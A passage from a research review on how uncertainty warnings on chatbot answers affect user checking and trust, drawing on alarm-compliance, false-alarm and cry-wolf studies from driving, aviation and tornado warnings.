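Outside experiments, expressions of doubt have a much weaker link with checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. They came from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release, the latest in October 2025. A language model labelled each reply. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these.

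After an answer that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 10% higher (for example, about 22 checks per 100 acceptances instead of 20), and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 4% higher. The topic, type of request and position in the conversation predicted users' reactions somewhat better than all the measured features of the answer combined, but neither set predicted them well.

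This small association contrasts with the jump from 30% to 70% in the pilot study, but the two studies measured different things. Biswas and Lin could not see whether users opened a link or searched elsewhere, so a user who did so without mentioning it would count as accepting the answer. They also didn't know which answers were wrong. The uncertain answers may have been on different kinds of question from the others, so the association doesn't show how the doubt itself affected users.

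Users may have had little to check the answers against. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, reports, experts or similar authorities, but only 1.3% contained a visible web address, although the saved records may be missing some links that users saw. A warning to check an answer is less useful when the answer refers to "research" without naming any.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the AI in about 71% or more of their replies. The 28.7% average therefore includes many people who almost never question an answer, and they have the most to gain from a warning.

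### Users' confidence in themselves

People also have to decide whether to trust their own judgment over the AI's, and advice can distort that decision. In the LSAT task, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions about whether to follow GPT-4o than after good ones. Of the individual versions, only the one with highlighted words showed this pattern clearly. But with the standing notice, confidence rose more when people accepted right advice than when they accepted wrong advice, as it should. Like the notice's other benefit, this appeared only on the LSAT questions.

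Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied open-ended work, where advice isn't simply right or wrong. Their participants planned events such as a camping trip or a team retreat. In one experiment, 200 people could ask for an AI-written plan. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive a plan or not. Receiving a plan raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

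The researchers removed an important step from each AI-written plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step, even though the instructions warned that such systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Everyone saw this warning, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little. Better highlighting wouldn't solve this problem, because a missing step has no text to highlight.

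Uncertainty displays can also lower people's confidence without improving their answers. Villavicencio and colleagues found that participants' average confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with a score for the whole answer and 3.96 with the diagram. Accuracy stayed about the same. Lower confidence could still be useful if it led people to ask a doctor or put off a decision, but the study couldn't test this because participants had to answer every question.

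### Do warnings change awareness more than behaviour?

Blanchard and colleagues argue that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, and call Bo and colleagues' experiment the most direct evidence for this. That is an odd choice, because the standing notice reduced how much the advice influenced people's jar estimates but did not significantly change how accurate they thought the advice was.

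In other results that also count against the claim, behaviour changed more than the measured attitudes. Coloured numbers doubled accuracy on the hard car comparison, while ratings of the tool's reliability fell only slightly, from 4.1 out of 5 to 3.8 or 4.0. The diagram of reasoning steps changed how often people checked medical answers but did not significantly change their confidence in the AI's answers.

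Two other studies that Blanchard and colleagues summarise offer better support. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) found that teaching people to distrust AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. *Behavioral indicators of overreliance during interaction with conversational language models* (2026) followed 77 people using a chatbot with planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated over a false claim and then accepted it.

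Even thorough training does not fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, and it did not test warnings.

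The claim is therefore plausible for general messages that AI makes mistakes, but too broad for warnings about particular answers. It is also hard to test because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, few studies measure scepticism directly. Most infer it from a change in reliance, so they can't compare how much scepticism and reliance each changed. Ratings of an answer are also a poor substitute for decisions. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the effects of confidence and source indicators on ratings disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that warnings often change how much people rely on an AI, but less often improve their choice of which answers to accept.

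### Short sessions, paid participants and simulated warnings

Most of these experiments tested paid participants in a single short session, typically about 10 minutes for the LSAT and jar tasks and about 20 for the medical questions with expressions of doubt. The participants had no personal stake in the answers. Someone worried about their own symptoms might check more carefully, or might accept a reassuring answer more readily.

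The participants were probably more attentive than the public. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 people under rules designed to remove bots and careless participants, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 people for failing screening or attention checks. These exclusions make the data cleaner, but inattentive users are some of the people who most need warnings. A search panel beside every answer may also have prompted checks that people wouldn't make in an ordinary chat window.

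Most important for judging a real product, the AI was wrong about half the time in several of these experiments. That favours warnings, because there are many errors to prevent and few right answers to lose. The results for randomly placed doubt make it possible to estimate what would happen at other error rates. First-person doubt lowered acceptance of a wrong answer by 8.4 points and of a right answer by 3.0. If a share w of flagged answers is wrong, the change in accuracy on flagged answers, in percentage points, is

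8.4w − 3.0(1 − w)

This is above zero only when w, the warning precision, exceeds 26%. Impersonal doubt lowered acceptance by 15.2 and 11.7 points, so it would need precision above 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, treat rejecting a right answer as being as bad as accepting a wrong one, and leave out the general caution that made people question unflagged answers.

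In the earlier example of a model that gets 2% of its answers wrong, warning precision was 14%, below both thresholds. First-person doubt would lower accuracy on the flagged answers by about 1.4 points, because most people would still accept them. Rejecting them all would lower accuracy much more.

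## What false alarms and missed errors do to later warnings

Most experiments with AI warnings end within half an hour, but regular users of a chatbot may see its warnings hundreds of times and get a sense of how often they are right. They might ignore the next warning after many false alarms, or start checking answers without warnings after many missed errors. Researchers have studied both reactions for decades with alarms in cockpits, cars and control rooms.

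### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to alarms, distinguishes compliance, which means acting as a warning suggests, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when no warning appears. Someone who looks up a flagged drug dose is complying, and someone who takes an unflagged dose without looking it up is relying. In research on AI advice, "reliance" usually means accepting answers in general, but in alarm research it has only this narrower meaning.

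In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain that users should comply with warnings more when a larger share of them are true, and rely more on the absence of a warning when fewer errors go unflagged. Lowering the warning cutoff catches more errors but causes more false alarms, so users should then comply less and rely more.

### How false alarms damaged both responses

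People don't keep the two responses separate, according to *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They also had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group had no aid, and the other three heard voice alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of the 80 trials.

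| | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Warning precision | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Share of silent trials with a failure | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance. People whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than people with no aid.

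False alarms seem to have reduced reliance too. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so people could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But their tracking error averaged 243 even before any alert, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for people with a perfect aid or no aid. This suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. The aid that missed failures also worsened tracking, with an average error of 182, but people still responded quickly to its alerts.

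The evidence about reliance has a weakness. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so people could expect to have to check an alert. They may have sensibly read the gauge early to prepare, which is one explanation Dixon and colleagues consider.

The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoids this problem. Sixty students looked at pictures of nine blurred digits and decided whether one was a 3. Before each picture, they saw either a red cue, meaning there was a 3, or a green cue, meaning there wasn't. When the researchers varied the accuracy of the green cues, compliance with the red ones did not change. When they varied the red cues and kept the green ones 90% accurate, people relied on green if red was right 95% of the time, but not if red was right 75% of the time. This suggests that too many false alarms from a chatbot could make people doubt its unflagged answers, even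 when those answers are as reliable as before.

### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that an aid's break-even point is about 70% reliability. Schuler and Yang cite this figure in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* as the level below which an aid may not be worth using. Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were less reliable than this.

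That figure is the share of all cases in which the aid is right, so it is a poor guide when errors are rare. In the earlier example, the model gets 2% of its answers wrong, so software that never warned anyone would be right 98% of the time. The detector classifies about 90% of answers correctly, well above the break-even point, but only 14% of its warnings flag answers that are actually wrong.

People may keep relying on a poor aid. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with help from a system designed to be either better or worse at the task than they were. Telling the students after each decision whether they had been right improved their use of the better system but did not stop them from following the worse one.

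An average can also hide large differences in how people respond to warnings. Schuler and Yang had 41 students search photographs for threats while doing a tracking task, with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%. By the last quarter, 16 people followed more than 90% of alarms without checking, while 15 did so for fewer than 10%. Similarly, if users check half of all flagged AI answers overall, some might check nearly all of them and others almost none.

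### Evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect

The idea that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings is often called the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alarms can sometimes help. Student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned of possible collisions. One group of 12 had an alert that gave as many false alarms as misses, and another 12 had one that gave four false alarms for every miss. The second group detected possible collisions much more accurately and tracked better. They responded to them more slowly in some conditions, but not overall.

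Recent driving experiments give mixed results. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 drivers in a simulator three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when both groups had had one true and one false alert, the delays were similar, at 4.0 and 3.6 seconds. One true alert seems to have reversed most of the effect of the false one.

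*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) reports an experiment with 110 drivers. One false alert made no significant difference to drivers' next response. At the third event, though, drivers who had received at least one false alert took 18.3 seconds to move over, compared with 14.2 seconds for those who had received only true alerts.

Song and Wolfe (2026) found a stronger effect in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, all of which contained a hazard. Beeps helped them locate it faster, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second late and were missing from a fifth of the clips. In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, half the clips had no hazard and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps no longer helped, whether 80% or 50% of them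 were true. Hazards were also less common, so false alarms may not explain the whole change. Drivers were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement.

Tornado warnings are a harder test of the cry-wolf effect, because about 75% of those issued in the US are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and concluded that fears of complacency "may be overblown". A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

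Other studies do find an effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Fadurudeen, whose own study tested an AI weather assistant, cites research in which county false alarm rates predicted people's responses but not their perceptions of how common false alarms were. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because surveys depend on what people report about their behaviour and death counts don't show whether anyone ignored a warning.

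Some people do change their behaviour after false alarms. Nautilus interviewed a resident of Carnation, a town whose emergency siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake. She said that if it went off again, she would wait to find out whether the emergency was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

### What may explain the difference

Warning precision alone doesn't explain these results:

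| Evidence | Share of warnings that were true | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, gauge | 56% | Slower responses and less accurate detection |
| Wickens and Colcombe, aircraft | 72% | More accurate detection, some slower responses |
| Schuler and Yang, threats | 70% | Compliance rose on average, but people split into extremes |
| Song and Wolfe, road hazards | 50% or 80% | No benefit from warnings |
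| Weibull and colleagues (2026), emergency vehicles | Two of three | Slower response after an early false alert, then recovery |
| US tornado warnings | About 25% | Studies disagree |

One explanation is that the additional false alarms came with fewer missed conflicts. In the aircraft experiments, the event counts for the ordinary two-level alert show that the share of alerts that were correct fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences during which there was a conflict fell from 29% to 18%. Pilots could therefore rely more on silence without losing much confidence in the alerts. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit when most alerts are false.

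The number of false alarms may matter as well as their share. Song and Wolfe note that their participants each saw at least 20 false alarms, while several driving studies with milder effects included eight or fewer. They suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number before they stop using a warning. If so, chatbot users could reach that number quickly. With the detector and 2% error rate from the earlier example, a user would get 20 false alarms in about 200 answers.

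People may also forgive an alarm if they can see why it happened. Song and Wolfe cite driving studies that distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones, which have a plausible cause but turn out not to matter. For example, a pedestrian who steps towards the road and then stops could trigger an unnecessary alarm. These alarms reduce compliance less than false ones do. This may help explain the tornado surveys, since a storm that misses one street may hit another nearby. It also gives developers a reason to state why they flagged an answer. A correct warning that a linked page contains no dose is still accurate even if the dose in the answer turns out to be right.

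The wording of a warning could have a similar effect. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. By that reasoning, a false alarm would reduce compliance less if the warning read "This dose may be wrong" rather than "This dose is wrong".

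Finally, the stakes are usually higher with tornado warnings than with chatbot warnings. Sheltering for a few minutes can save a person's life, so it can make sense to comply even if three in four tornado warnings are false. Checking a chatbot's answer about a film's release date has much less benefit. People may come to ignore warnings on such answers and then also ignore one on an answer about a drug dose, especially if the two warnings look the same.

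### What people infer when there is no warning

Marking some items as doubtful can make the rest look as if someone has checked them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the other headlines as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings. A second experiment found the same pattern in people's willingness to consider sharing headlines. Adding "verified" labels to some true headlines removed the effect, probably because unlabeled headlines no longer seemed to have passed a check.

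Some extra trust in unflagged AI answers is appropriate if fewer of them are wrong. But users may treat a low error rate as zero, or assume that the system checked every sentence when it checked only those with citations.

Researchers do not seem to have tested the implied truth effect directly with AI answers. Kim and colleagues came close with their medical questions, but they found the opposite pattern, in which doubt on some answers seemed to make people more careful with the rest. However, the doubt appeared at random, and with only eight questions, people had little chance to learn what its absence meant. The word shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested may have produced an implied truth effect within single answers.

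"Verified" labels may not be a safe remedy for chatbots, because they could make wrong answers more convincing, as highlights did when Nguyen and colleagues tested them. A label such as "The linked page supports this sentence" would be safer, because readers could see what the system checked.

### Habituation and learned distrust

People can stop responding to a warning for two reasons. With habituation, they pay less attention to it because they have seen it many times, whether or not it is accurate. With learned distrust, they still notice the warning but give it less weight because it has been wrong before.

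Users can stop noticing a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes", but they have little reason to distrust it because it is always true. A conditional warning, which appears only on some answers, can be both overlooked and distrusted. People may stop noticing one that appears on 30% of answers, even if it is nearly always right. If a warning appears only once a week but is usually wrong, they may notice it every time and still dismiss it.

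A new colour or position may regain the attention of someone habituated to a warning, but it won't help someone who has learned that the warnings are wrong. That person needs more accurate warnings and some way to see that they have improved. An experiment would have to vary a warning's appearance and its precision independently to separate the two causes.

In the driving clips, distrust may explain better than habituation why the beeps didn't help drivers find hazards. Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may have become habituated to the beeps. But in clips with no hazard, drivers answered faster when a false beep sounded than when there was no beep, so they had not stopped hearing the beeps.

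### When the assistant is repeatedly wrong

People learn distrust only if they find out that something was wrong. A chatbot user may never learn whether an answer was right, whereas a driver soon sees that no ambulance is coming. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much this matters, but did not test warnings on individual answers.

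In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of the questions with a GPT-4.5 assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. Students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

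Students did learn from this feedback. When the consistently wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% of students in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the fifth, however, it still persuaded 61%, compared with 95% for the assistant that had always been right. Students had been unsure about the fifth question, which probably made them easier to persuade. People may therefore be most likely to follow a bad assistant when they are unsure and most need accurate help.

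The second experiment repeated the procedure without feedback. In that experiment and the no-feedback part of the third, an assistant's record of being right or wrong did not reliably affect how persuasive it was. In Jones and colleagues' main figures, people with feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%.

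Everyone in the first two experiments read that "The advisor may not always be correct" and was asked to think critically. These instructions were much like a standing notice, and people still could not identify the bad assistant without feedback. Because everyone saw them, the experiments can't show whether they made people a little more careful.

These results suggest that without feedback, false alarms may do less damage than in alarm experiments, because users won't know that the flagged answers were right. But users also won't learn that a good warning deserves attention, or that a system often misses errors. Those who check flagged answers will discover the false alarms but may never discover the errors they accept in unflagged answers. They could therefore underrate the warnings and overestimate the accuracy of unflagged answers.

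There is very little long-term evidence on how false alarms and missed errors affect the way chatbot users respond to later warnings. To find out whether people learn to use a warning well, researchers would have to randomly assign users to warnings with higher or lower precision, follow them for months, and record what they check when a warning appears and when it doesn't.
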